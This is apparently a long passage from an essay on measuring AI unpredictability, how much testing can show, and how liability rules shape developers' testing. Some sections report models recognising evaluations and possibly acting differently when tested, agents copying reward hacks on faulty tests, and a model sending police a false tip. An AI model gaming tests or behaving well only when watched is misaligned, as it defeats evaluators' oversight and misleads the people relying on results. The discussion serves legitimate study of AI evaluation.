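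*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) fills in missing scores in an 84-by-133 table of models' public benchmark results. Its method, too, cannot reliably predict scores for a model whose profile is unlike any other in the table, but it can identify which predictions have weak support, and the paper recommends running the actual benchmark in those cases. This is a small example of a scaled standard, in which a developer tests more where earlier models are a poor guide. The method is meant to save money on benchmarks, and a regulator would need a version for dangerous behaviour.

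Forecast errors partly reflect the forecaster's skill, so a court should not treat an error caused by careless forecasting as evidence that a model is unpredictable. The way performance is measured may also change. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) audited the evidence behind such forecasts and found that benchmark versions did not always keep the same scale, testing procedures changed, and many of the observations came from a few sources.

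### Behaviour that nobody had thought of

No metric can score a system on a behaviour that is missing from the test, but it is sometimes possible to estimate how many surprises remain. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist catches will belong to a new species. The estimate is roughly the number of species caught exactly once divided by the total number of animals caught.

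A developer could treat kinds of failure as species and estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. The estimate is the share of reported failures that are the only examples of their kind, so if users have reported 200 failures and 12 are the only examples of their kind, the chance is about 6%. A developer whose estimate was 30% would have a much stronger reason to keep looking for new kinds of failure.

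A system's measured unpredictability depends on how its failures are classified. If an AI system submits a false tip through a stranger's website, the failure could be counted as one more unwanted action on a website or as the first forged witness statement. Lawyers have the same argument about whether an accident was foreseeable. A developer that wanted a low measure of unpredictability could use broad categories, so that fewer failures would count as new.

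### Could a court use any of these numbers?

A legal standard would need a measure that gives similar results on different tasks, is hard to game and has some connection with harm.

None of these measures is very stable. Rabanser and colleagues got different trends on their two benchmarks, and Zhou and colleagues' predictions were less accurate on benchmarks they had not used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that results depend heavily on which examples and prompts are used, and that benchmarks often fail to predict real-world performance. It would therefore make little sense to give a model a single unpredictability score and base the amount of testing on it.

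A score for one system doing one job is more promising. An airline could measure how consistently its agent handles refunds, using its own refund rules. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores before an agent moves from a trial to real use. They also think reliability requirements should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a good assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable on its own. Under their proposal, the standard depends on whether anyone can catch the mistakes, which directly affects expected harm.

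Rabanser and colleagues warn that a developer could raise its scores without fixing the underlying failures. A developer could store an agent's first answer to each question and repeat it, which would make the agent perfectly consistent even when it was wrong. It could also achieve perfect calibration by having the agent report its average success rate every time, as in the earlier table. The Brier score is harder to game this way, because an agent gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability of success for each task. But a developer can still improve a Brier score by choosing easy tasks. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time and always reports 99% confidence scores 0.99, even if it can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

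Developers can also train models to be more predictable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes models so that a fixed method forecasts their worst risks more accurately. This could be an improvement, because a developer that knows the risk can decide whether to accept it. But such training could also defeat the purpose of a legal test if the model became easy to forecast only by the regulators' method, or if its risk became easier to forecast without getting lower.

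Secret tasks and independent testers would make the tests harder to game, but the most realistic forecasts require data from private conversations, which OpenAI acknowledges AI companies usually cannot share with independent researchers. A court could order a company to hand over records after an accident, but that would be too late for a rule about testing before release.

### A consistently harmful system

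Measured unpredictability is weakest as a guide to harm. Suppose two systems decide claims for a benefits office. One wrongly rejects everybody with a hyphenated surname, who make up 10% of applicants, and handles all other claims correctly. The other wrongly rejects 1% of applicants at random. The first system's errors are easier to predict, but it wrongly rejects ten times as many people.

| | Rejects hyphenated surnames | Rejects 1% at random |
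|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections per 1,000 applicants | 100 | 10 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.96 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.99 |

The first system does ten times as much harm but scores as more predictable on both measures. If rewording a claim doesn't change the system's decision, it also has perfect prompt robustness, and if it reports 90% confidence in every decision, it has perfect calibration. A system can score well on these metrics by behaving the same way each time, whether or not the behaviour is good. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that agents can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that their users don't want.

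They do measure harm, but they keep it out of the overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a moderate one and 1 for a serious one, so a serious violation counts as much as four minor ones. That ratio is far too low if the minor violation is a misplaced file and the serious one is a deleted database. But with realistic weights, the calculation would be the P × L of the Hand formula, and unpredictability would have no separate role.

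Someone who favours a scaled standard could answer that the random system needs more testing because its errors are harder to find. A single trial claim with a hyphenated name would expose the other system's fault, and its developer could then correct it for everyone. That is a fair point about how long each developer should keep testing. But if the benefits office could run only one test this week, it should test the second system with a hyphenated name.

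## How much testing could show, and at what cost

Rare failures are much harder to find than the fault with hyphenated surnames, because a developer has to run a great many tests in which nothing goes wrong before one appears.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent completes n test runs without a serious failure. If it fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

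(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). Showing that it fails at most once in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, and showing that it fails at most once in a million takes about 3 million.

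Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and regulators require it, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If a drug harms none of 1,500 patients, it might still harm as many as 1 in 500. The rule gives an upper limit on the risk rather than an estimate of it, so after a small trial it can make a very rare side effect look common.

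Even a good system will often fail at least once in testing. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 runs is ten times better than a limit of 1 in 10,000, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs. The developer then needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim after one failure, or about 63,000 after two.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to AI safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful answer to a benchmark's 520 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be about 1 in 175. A clean result is good evidence about common harms, but much weaker evidence about rare ones. It multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14 when the two possible rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, but by only 1.3 when they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000.

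A more discriminating test can be more informative than a larger one. In one of Kaur's examples, a team of attackers can get harmful answers from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. One failure by this team to get a harmful answer is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 1-in-1,000 case. Kaur invented these figures as an illustration, and nobody knows how often such a team would miss the rarest harms.

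### Driving to prove safety

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles of test-driving it would take to show that driverless cars were safe. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing it would probably take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

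Fleets have since become much larger. The 4,488 cars that Waymo recalled in November 2026 would need about 100 days to drive the 275 million miles. Waymo had covered almost that distance without a human driver by June, but it drove many of those miles as a taxi service, so the public took part in the test. That distance is enough to compare injury rates, because injuries are much more common than deaths. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as deadly as human drivers, and more if they were safer.

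### Repeats and situations

The rule of three counts independent runs, but developers often run the same scenario many times. Suppose a developer writes 600 scenarios and runs each one 50 times, which makes 30,000 runs. If the agent fails once in a scenario, it is more likely to fail there again, so the runs carry less information than they seem to. A standard correction multiplies the required number of runs by:

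1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 50 runs and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 10.8, so the developer needs 324,000 runs, spread over 6,480 scenarios.

Suppose that 1 in 2,000 scenarios is a trap in which the agent fails 20% of the time, and that it never fails elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is about 0.2. Running a trap scenario fifty times will almost certainly expose the failure, but the developer has to write that scenario first. A set of 600 scenarios has only a 26% chance of including a trap, compared with 96% for a set of 6,480. The correction is approximate, because the right number depends on how the failures cluster.

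Real correlations can be higher. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran questions from the GAIA benchmark 64 times each and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty. These figures are for ordinary right and wrong answers. If serious failures cluster as much, testing each scenario 50 times would raise the total to between about 480,000 and 1.2 million runs.

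For a fixed number of runs, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend using as many different tasks as possible. But a new scenario usually costs more than another run. If a scenario costs $20 to write and a run costs 10 cents, bounding the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 with a correlation of 0.2 would cost:

| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Total runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | $603,000 |
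| 10 | 8,400 | 84,000 | $176,400 |
| 50 | 6,480 | 324,000 | $162,000 |
| 500 | 6,048 | 3,024,000 | $423,360 |

Repeats save money up to a point, after which they mostly confirm what the developer already knows.

How many repeats are useful depends on the kind of unpredictability. The steady airline agent always gets the same result on the same request, so its correlation is 1. Repeating a request would reveal nothing, so its developer needs to test more requests instead. The erratic agent is equally likely to fail on any request, so its correlation is 0 and a repeat is as informative as a new request. But one success is weak evidence that it will succeed on the same request next time. If a particular request matters a lot, the developer needs about 300 repeats without a failure to show that the agent fails on it less than 1% of the time.

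So a regulator could not use a consistency score alone to decide how much testing to require. A low score is a reason to repeat each test more times, but a high score does not justify testing fewer situations.

Small tests will often be inconclusive, and a legal standard should allow for that. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a method for testing agents with three possible verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. In one example, an agent has to succeed at least 85% of the time. After 50 runs, its true success rate could still be as low as 78.9%, so the verdict is inconclusive.

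### Tests that differ from real use

More runs give a more precise estimate of how often a system fails in the test, but it may fail more or less often with real users. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents on simulated customers. The simulated customers wrote more than real ones. Only 22% of them used 50 words or fewer in a whole conversation, compared with 89% of real customers.

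The simulation still identified the best and worst of four versions of an agent, although it swapped the middle two. It gave the worst version a failure score of 0.56, compared with 0.44 with real customers. That is accurate enough for Nubank, which uses the simulation to choose versions for a live trial. It would be a poor basis for enforcing a legal limit of 0.5, because this version would fail in the simulation but pass with real customers. The simulation also used made-up replies from the bank's systems, so it could not reveal faults in those systems.

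Replaying real conversations avoids some of these problems, but Williams and colleagues still made one very large error. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had searched for something, in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases. After release, the rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the real one. They calculate that without those differences, their worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Replaying ten times as many conversations in the same setup would not have corrected the error.

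### Models that recognise a test

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into the two groups, it correctly labelled at least 98.9% of traditional tests and mislabelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. A test was often recognisable from its format, for example when a question looked like an exam. Replayed conversations looked much more like real ones.

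Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a similar task in *EvalDetectBench*. The models' discrimination scores were between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study each scored higher than the same company's older models.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. But it also cites researchers who trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, and an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model it was testing seemed to have recognised the evaluation. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found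 that all six models it examined distinguished tests from real use in their internal activity.

If recognising a test does affect a model's behaviour, extra runs help little. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass 3 million runs and then misbehave with its first customer. More realistic tests would help, as would comparing test results with the model's behaviour after release.

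### Testing a version that no longer exists

A test run with no failures is evidence about the version of the agent that was tested. Nubank's developers made five versions of one agent in 22 days. Their simulator took up to ten minutes to produce 100 conversations. At ten minutes per 100, 30,000 conversations would take about two days and 324,000 about 22 days, unless the bank ran several batches at once. The agent might change several times before the larger test finished.

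A system can also change between releases. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. Changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this variation, and a test before release would miss the effects of later changes.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Some behaviour appears only when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave the agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail, and told them not to cheat. An agent could honestly submit correct code or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

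Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents running the same model into teams that shared a record of everyone's work. Of the agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents gave warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

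These results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Some agents may have copied a cheat because it showed them how to pass rather than because they took it as permission.

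Still, the experiments show how misleading solo tests can be. With 10,000 solo runs, a developer could measure the 7% rate to within about half a percentage point without learning that it could rise to 94%. Vaid recommends letting agents see one another's graded work during safety tests. That would make testing more expensive, because 256 agents that copy one another provide far less evidence than 256 independent runs.

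### When testing falls short

A developer that cannot run enough tests can release the system in stages. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies for driverless cars, along with regulations that change as evidence comes in. Nubank gives a new agent to some customers and compares the results before offering it to everyone.

A developer can use the rule of three to decide how quickly to expand. After n conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, so the next 10n conversations could include about 30 failures. If the next stage has 2n conversations instead, it could include about six. These figures are the same however large n is. Six failures may be acceptable if they are wrong refunds, which the airline can correct, but a developer should not expand this quickly if each failure could be a death.

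Monitoring can reduce the testing needed. If a monitor stops 90% of failures before they hurt anyone, the agent can fail ten times as often for the same harm, so 3,000 clean runs can replace 30,000. The developer can check the monitor by planting failures. If it catches all 29 in a test, it very probably catches at least 90% of failures like those. However, real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones, and a monitor that raises the alarm after the harm is done can't prevent it. For example, Anthropic took ten weeks to discover that its model had sent the police a false tip.

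Limiting what a system can do reduces risk even if nobody knows how often the system fails. An agent that cannot submit forms will not send a false tip through one, whether or not anyone thought of that danger, but it also cannot submit useful forms.

A formal proof can cover every possible input, so it doesn't rely on a sample of test runs. But somebody has to state the property in mathematical terms, and the assumptions behind the proof have to hold in the real system. An engineer could prove that an airline's payment software never refunds more than the price of the ticket, whatever request an agent sends, but nobody knows how to state "gives fair advice" precisely enough to prove it. For now, proofs work better for the ordinary software around a learned system than for the learned system itself.

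The choice of method depends mostly on whether people can undo the harm. Staged release and monitoring work well for frequent, correctable mistakes. Narrower use and proofs are better where one failure would be a disaster, because they do not depend on learning from a failure.

### An illustration: a refund agent

The following scaled standard is an illustration, with invented thresholds, for an airline's AI agent that decides refund claims. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations in Rabanser and colleagues' airline tests. Most of this agent's failures are harmless, such as passing an easy claim to staff. A failure is serious if the agent refuses a valid claim, because the customer could lose the full amount.

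The main rule is that the largest claim the agent may decide alone, multiplied by the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures, must not exceed five cents. The airline starts with a pilot in which staff make every decision, and measures how the agent would have done:

| Measure | Score | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and outcome consistency | 90% and 0.712 | The correlation is 0.2, so the agent needs 2.8 times as many runs |
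| Prompt robustness (minimum 0.9) | 0.85 | Customers fill in a form instead of describing the claim in their own words |
| Discrimination (minimum 0.8) | 0.65 | Staff check a random sample of decisions, because the agent's confidence is a poor guide |

The correlation follows from the success rate a and the outcome consistency C:

ρ = (C − (2a − 1)²) / (4a(1 − a))

With these scores, that is (0.712 − 0.64) / 0.36, or 0.2. The airline then tests each claim ten times, so the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The number of clean runs determines which claims the agent may decide:

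| Largest claim | Highest allowed failure rate | Clean runs if independent | With a correlation of 0.2 | With a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 840 | 2,460 |
| $50 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8,400 | 24,600 |
| $500 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 84,000 | 246,000 |

This agent needs 8,400 clean runs on 840 different claims to decide claims of up to $50. Those runs would take about 14 hours at the speed of Nubank's simulator. For claims of up to $500, the runs would take about six days, and the airline would need 8,400 different claims, which could cost more than the runs.

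An agent with the same success rate and a correlation of 0.8 would have a better consistency score, 0.928, but testing it would take almost three times as many runs. Its failures would be concentrated in fewer claims, so the airline would be more likely to miss them. The airline could use fewer runs by testing more claims and repeating each one less often.

The standard is stricter than the Hand formula because it uses the upper bound on the failure rate instead of the best estimate. If two agents seem equally safe but the airline has tested one of them less, that agent may decide only smaller claims until it has passed more tests.

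Three further rules address some of the limits of testing. At least half of the test claims must come from the airline's own records, which makes the test more realistic and harder for the agent to recognise as a test. If the agent makes a serious mistake and the airline fixes it, the count of clean runs starts again. A new underlying model must go through its own pilot and 300 clean runs or the equivalent, and then starts with claims of up to $5.

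The weakest part is the correlation, which the airline has to estimate from ordinary failures because serious ones are too rare. If serious failures cluster more than ordinary ones, the airline will run too few tests. The limit on claims also doesn't prevent harms unrelated to money, such as showing one passenger another's passport number. The airline should prevent those with ordinary software that lets the agent open only the logged-in customer's record.

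## Whether liability makes developers test more or learn less

The airline in this example tests its agent because a rule requires it. Few AI developers face such a detailed rule, so how much they test depends partly on what they expect to happen if someone sues them.

A developer that has tested thoroughly can show a jury its records as evidence of reasonable care. But if a test revealed a danger and the developer released the system anyway, the same records prove that it knew about the danger. Ramakrishnan adds that the records may help an injured person prove what caused the harm, and may lead to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish outrageous conduct.

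Suppose a test would show that a chatbot encourages self-harm in one of every 10,000 conversations with distressed users. A developer that would fix the fault has little reason to avoid the test, but one that would find the fix too expensive might be better off in court if it had never run the test.

### When it pays to find out

Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) studies a company's decision to learn how dangerous its activity is. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), Shavell found that under strict liability the company acquires the amount of information that is best for society. Under negligence, the result depends on exactly how courts define negligence.

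Suppose a new system is equally likely to be dangerous, with an expected harm of $1 million, or fairly safe, with an expected harm of $100,000. A $600,000 safeguard would prevent all the harm. Without more information, the safeguard isn't worth buying, because the average expected harm is $550,000. A test that reveals which kind of system it is would let the developer buy the safeguard only if the system is dangerous. The average cost to society would fall to $350,000, so the test is worth $200,000.

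The developer's own costs, leaving out the price of the test, depend on the rule:

| Liability rule | Without the test | With the test | Value of the test to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $550,000 | $350,000 | $200,000 |
| Negligence, judged by the system's real danger | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Negligence, judged by what the developer knew | $0 | $300,000 | −$300,000 |

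If courts consider only what the developer knew, a developer that doesn't test isn't liable for omitting the safeguard, which seemed too expensive. Testing would force it to buy the safeguard half the time, so it would refuse even a free test. Courts can correct this by treating the failure to run a worthwhile test as negligence in itself. In practice, they ask what a reasonable developer should have known, which makes ignorance a risky defence. But the injured person usually has to prove that a reasonable developer would have run the test.

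Louis Kaplow and Shavell found that negligence can also make companies want too much information. If the safeguard cost $400,000 and courts judged developers by the real danger, the test would be worth $150,000 to society but $200,000 to the developer. The developer would gain more because, if it learned its system was fairly safe, it could leave out the safeguard and the victims would bear the remaining harm.

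### Chemicals that nobody tested

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that American courts rewarded chemical makers for not testing, because people who fell ill had to produce research showing that the product could have caused their illness. The maker was usually best placed to do that research and had the most to lose from it.

Suppose a product earns its maker $2 million and is equally likely to be harmless or to cause $10 million of illness. If the product is harmful, the victims have a 10% chance of proving it without the maker's research and a 90% chance with it. A maker that doesn't test expects to pay $500,000 in damages. If it tests and finds the danger, its best option is to withdraw the product and give up the $2 million. Testing therefore costs it an average of $1 million. The maker is better off not testing, although the test would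 save society an average of $4 million. Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because the victims still have to prove causation.

Margaret Berger, another law professor, reached a similar conclusion the same year. In an article that Ramakrishnan cites, she explained why a company might rationally decide that testing and disclosing the results was not in its interest.

There is good evidence that companies did little testing. Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals on the market. Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) likewise found that the most basic safety facts were missing for most of the important chemicals. No one could feasibly learn everything people would like to know about a chemical. By the rule of three, showing that it causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals would take three million animals,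 plus three million controls. But much of the missing research would have required only a reasonable investment.

It is harder to show that liability was the reason companies did not test. Testing costs money, and Wagner also blamed markets and weak regulation. She found no attempt to measure how liability rules affect testing for long-term harms. In *Commons Ignorance* (2004), Wagner later concluded that, in both theory and practice, companies resist producing incriminating information when the stakes are high, and pay to discredit public research. This makes liability a more plausible explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of lawsuits from the fear of regulators or bad publicity.

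The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because Wagner's argument mainly concerns illnesses that appear years later and have many possible causes. An agent that deletes a company's database usually leaves a log, and the company notices the same day. A chatbot that gradually makes some users more delusional is more like a toxic chemical, because those users might have become ill anyway.

AI developers publish some unflattering results. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed its model's false tip to the police. A company determined to stay ignorant would be unlikely to do that, but outsiders cannot know how many tests a company decided not to run.

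### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the teenager's suicide. Ramakrishnan quotes their complaint's allegation that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by a day. The complaint also alleges that this cut months of safety testing to a week, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

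In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI relies on its testing, which it says included state-of-the-art tests on users' mental health that GPT-4o passed, as shown in a published scorecard. OpenAI also alleges that Raine already had a mental illness, which puts causation in dispute. These are the two sides' own accounts, not a court's findings.

OpenAI would have a weaker defence without the scorecard. But the most damaging allegations are about a rushed schedule and the staff who objected to it, rather than a bad test result. A company that wanted to avoid such allegations could give its testers more time, or it could discourage them from putting their objections in writing.

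Other suits make similar allegations about rushed testing, and more are being filed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI on a single day in October 2026. In the same week, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The more suits a company expects, the more it gains from a good testing record and the more it could lose from a bad one.

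### How the liability rule affects the records

A developer can use a good testing record to win a negligence case but not a strict liability case, though under strict liability it still gains by finding faults that are cheap to fix. A bad record hurts under both rules, because a jury that thinks the developer behaved badly may award punitive damages or more for pain and suffering.

Ramakrishnan argues that evidence of causation is more dangerous to a developer under strict liability than under negligence, because the victim doesn't also have to prove carelessness. Suppose a developer can either run a model on its own servers or let anyone download it. If a criminal uses the model in a cyberattack, the victims can trace the attack more easily through the developer's logs than to a downloaded copy. This gives the developer a reason to choose the download under either rule, even if it is riskier.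 But under negligence, choosing the riskier release without a good reason may itself be careless.

Negligence also gives injured people a reason to investigate what the company knew, and the public may learn from what they find. Ramakrishnan cites studies in which the threat to their reputations deterred companies more than damages did. Public exposure is therefore an advantage of negligence, but it also gives companies another reason not to create embarrassing records. Ramakrishnan accepts that, in some respects, each rule discourages investigation more than the other does.

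### A developer with too little to lose

Both rules work poorly when a company cannot pay for the harm it might do. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. A basic safety regime would cost $10 million and cut the risk to 1%. An advanced one would cost $50 million and cut it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one would cost $200 million and cut it to 0.1%.

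The comprehensive regime is clearly best for society because it prevents $800 million more in expected harm than the advanced one and costs $150 million more. But the developer can lose only $5 billion, so a 1% risk costs it an expected $50 million instead of $2 billion.

To work out what it would choose, assume that it cares only about its expected costs, has no insurance and earns the same under every regime. Assume also that victims can prove their case, that a liable developer loses all $5 billion, and that everyone knows which regime the courts require. The developer's expected costs, including the regime itself, are then:

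| Safety regime | Strict liability | Negligence, advanced regime required | Negligence, comprehensive regime required |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced one if that is enough to avoid liability. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give it a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but the figures don't support this, because that regime costs $200 million, twice what the developer expects to lose if it takes no precautions.

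If a court required the comprehensive regime, the developer would therefore choose the basic one, with $2 billion of expected harm. If the court required the advanced regime instead, the developer would comply, and the expected harm would be $1 billion. A developer unsure what the courts required would choose the advanced regime only if doing so gave it more than a 60% chance of avoiding liability. The comprehensive regime would be the cheapest choice only for a developer with more than $30 billion to lose under negligence, or more than $37.5 billion under strict liability. Only the largest AI companies have that much at stake.

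The developer also has too little reason to test. A test that cuts the risk by one percentage point is worth $2 billion to society but only $50 million to the developer. Ramakrishnan warns that after a disaster, a company facing bankruptcy might rush out another risky model, hoping to earn enough to survive.

### An experiment with unknown odds

Pannequin and Ropaul, in *Self-Insurance And Liability Insurance Under Ambiguity*, tested how people choose precautions under the two rules. Participants played a producer whose activity might cause an accident, and could pay to make any accident less severe. The experiment varied whether they knew the probability of an accident exactly or only imprecisely, and whether they could buy liability insurance.

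Under negligence, most choices matched the socially best level of precaution, whether or not participants knew the probability and whether or not they could buy insurance. Under strict liability, this was not true in any of the four cases. When participants knew the probability, most spent too much on precaution if they could not buy insurance and too little if they could. When they did not know the probability, their behaviour was more erratic and depended on how they felt about ambiguity.

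This is useful evidence because standard theory predicts that the two rules will work equally well when the probability is known. But the experiment set the legal standard at a fixed amount, even when the probability was unclear, and AI developers have no such figure. Participants also could not go bankrupt, and they chose how much to spend on precaution, not whether to learn the probability. The results support setting a definite standard more than they support negligence as it applies to AI today.

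### Outside testing and protection for disclosure

The most direct remedy is to require testing by outside evaluators. A bad report would still be evidence in court, but the developer could not avoid it by choosing not to test. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law will have to require frontier developers to investigate their risks and give independent people the power to check that they do.

Ramakrishnan also suggests that developers pay extra damages if they lose a suit and had not hired credible outside evaluators. Because extra damages have little effect on a bankrupt company, the officers and directors of such a developer could be personally liable after a catastrophe. Another option is to penalise a developer for leaving out a safety precaution that a comparable company used. A company that invents a good test would then give its rivals some reason to use it. Ramakrishnan doubts that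 penalties would be enough without regulation. Evaluators who depend on a developer for access may also hesitate to criticise it.

Another remedy is to protect developers that test and disclose what they find. Wagner complained that courts gave companies no reliable immunity even after an exemplary testing programme. Full immunity would leave injured people without compensation, and companies might do just enough testing to qualify. A narrower rule could bar plaintiffs from using a test result to claim punitive damages if the developer disclosed it promptly and acted on it. Similarly, plaintiffs in American federal courts already cannot use repairs a defendant made after an accident to prove negligence.

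This protection would help a developer that worries about how its records will look, but not the maker in the chemical example, which avoids testing because it would have to withdraw a profitable product.

### A presumption against developers that did not test

To get that maker to test, the law has to make ignorance more expensive. If courts presumed that an untested product caused the illness, the maker would expect to pay at least $5 million if it didn't test, so it would choose to test and lose an average of $1 million. Berger similarly proposed no longer requiring proof that a substance can cause the disease, and holding companies liable for failing to develop and share information about its risks. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, also wants liability rules to make companies investigate what they have chosen not to know.

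Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* applies the idea to AI. The paradox is that an AI system's creators are best able to foresee its harmful behaviour but have the least incentive to do so. Rane would have courts presume that AI should not make decisions that could seriously harm people. Developers could rebut that presumption with evidence such as independent tests on a representative sample of real uses, and with data and code that others can check.

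This seems workable for Rane's own examples, a self-driving car and a hiring tool. It is harder for a general-purpose model, because nobody has a representative sample of its uses before release. A presumption about causation can also make companies pay for harm they did not cause, since people who became ill for other reasons could rely on it. The presumption would be fairer if it applied only when the developer skipped a test that was clearly worth its cost.

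### Insurance

Insurers could demand tests before they cover a system, but insurance can also make companies prefer not to test. Suppose an insurer charges $550,000 to cover the untested system from the first example, $1 million if a test shows that it is dangerous, and $100,000 if the test shows that it is fairly safe. If nothing could make the dangerous version safer, testing would only replace a known premium with an uncertain one that has the same average. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a company that dislikes risk may then refuse even a free test. If the test also showed when to buy the $600,000 safeguard, the average cost would fall to $350,000, and only a very cautious company would refuse the test.

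Insured people may also have less reason to be careful. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite studies showing that American doctors rarely pay malpractice claims out of their own pockets. Insurers can restore some of the incentive by charging more to customers who have a bad record or have done no testing.

Compulsory insurance could also solve the insolvency problem. If the developer with $5 billion had to insure the whole $200 billion at premiums that matched its risk, the comprehensive regime would cost it $400 million in all, and the basic one just over $2 billion. Even $40 billion of cover would make the comprehensive regime the cheapest. But the insurer would have to tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.5% risk of a disaster that has never happened, and it might not want to sell that much cover.

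### Making the law depend on a measurement

A scaled standard could discourage developers from measuring unpredictability. Suppose the law requires $100,000 of testing for a predictable system and $1 million for an unpredictable one, and finding out which kind a system is costs $50,000. If the law treats unmeasured systems as predictable, no developer will want to pay for a measurement that could only increase its costs. If the law treats them as unpredictable, a developer will measure its system as long as there is at least a 6% chance that it will turn out to be predictable.

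The illustrative standard for the airline's refund agent mostly encourages testing, because it lets an agent with few tests decide only small claims. But it also restarts the count of clean runs after each fix, which gives the airline a reason not to notice serious mistakes. Someone other than the airline should therefore check a random sample of refused claims.

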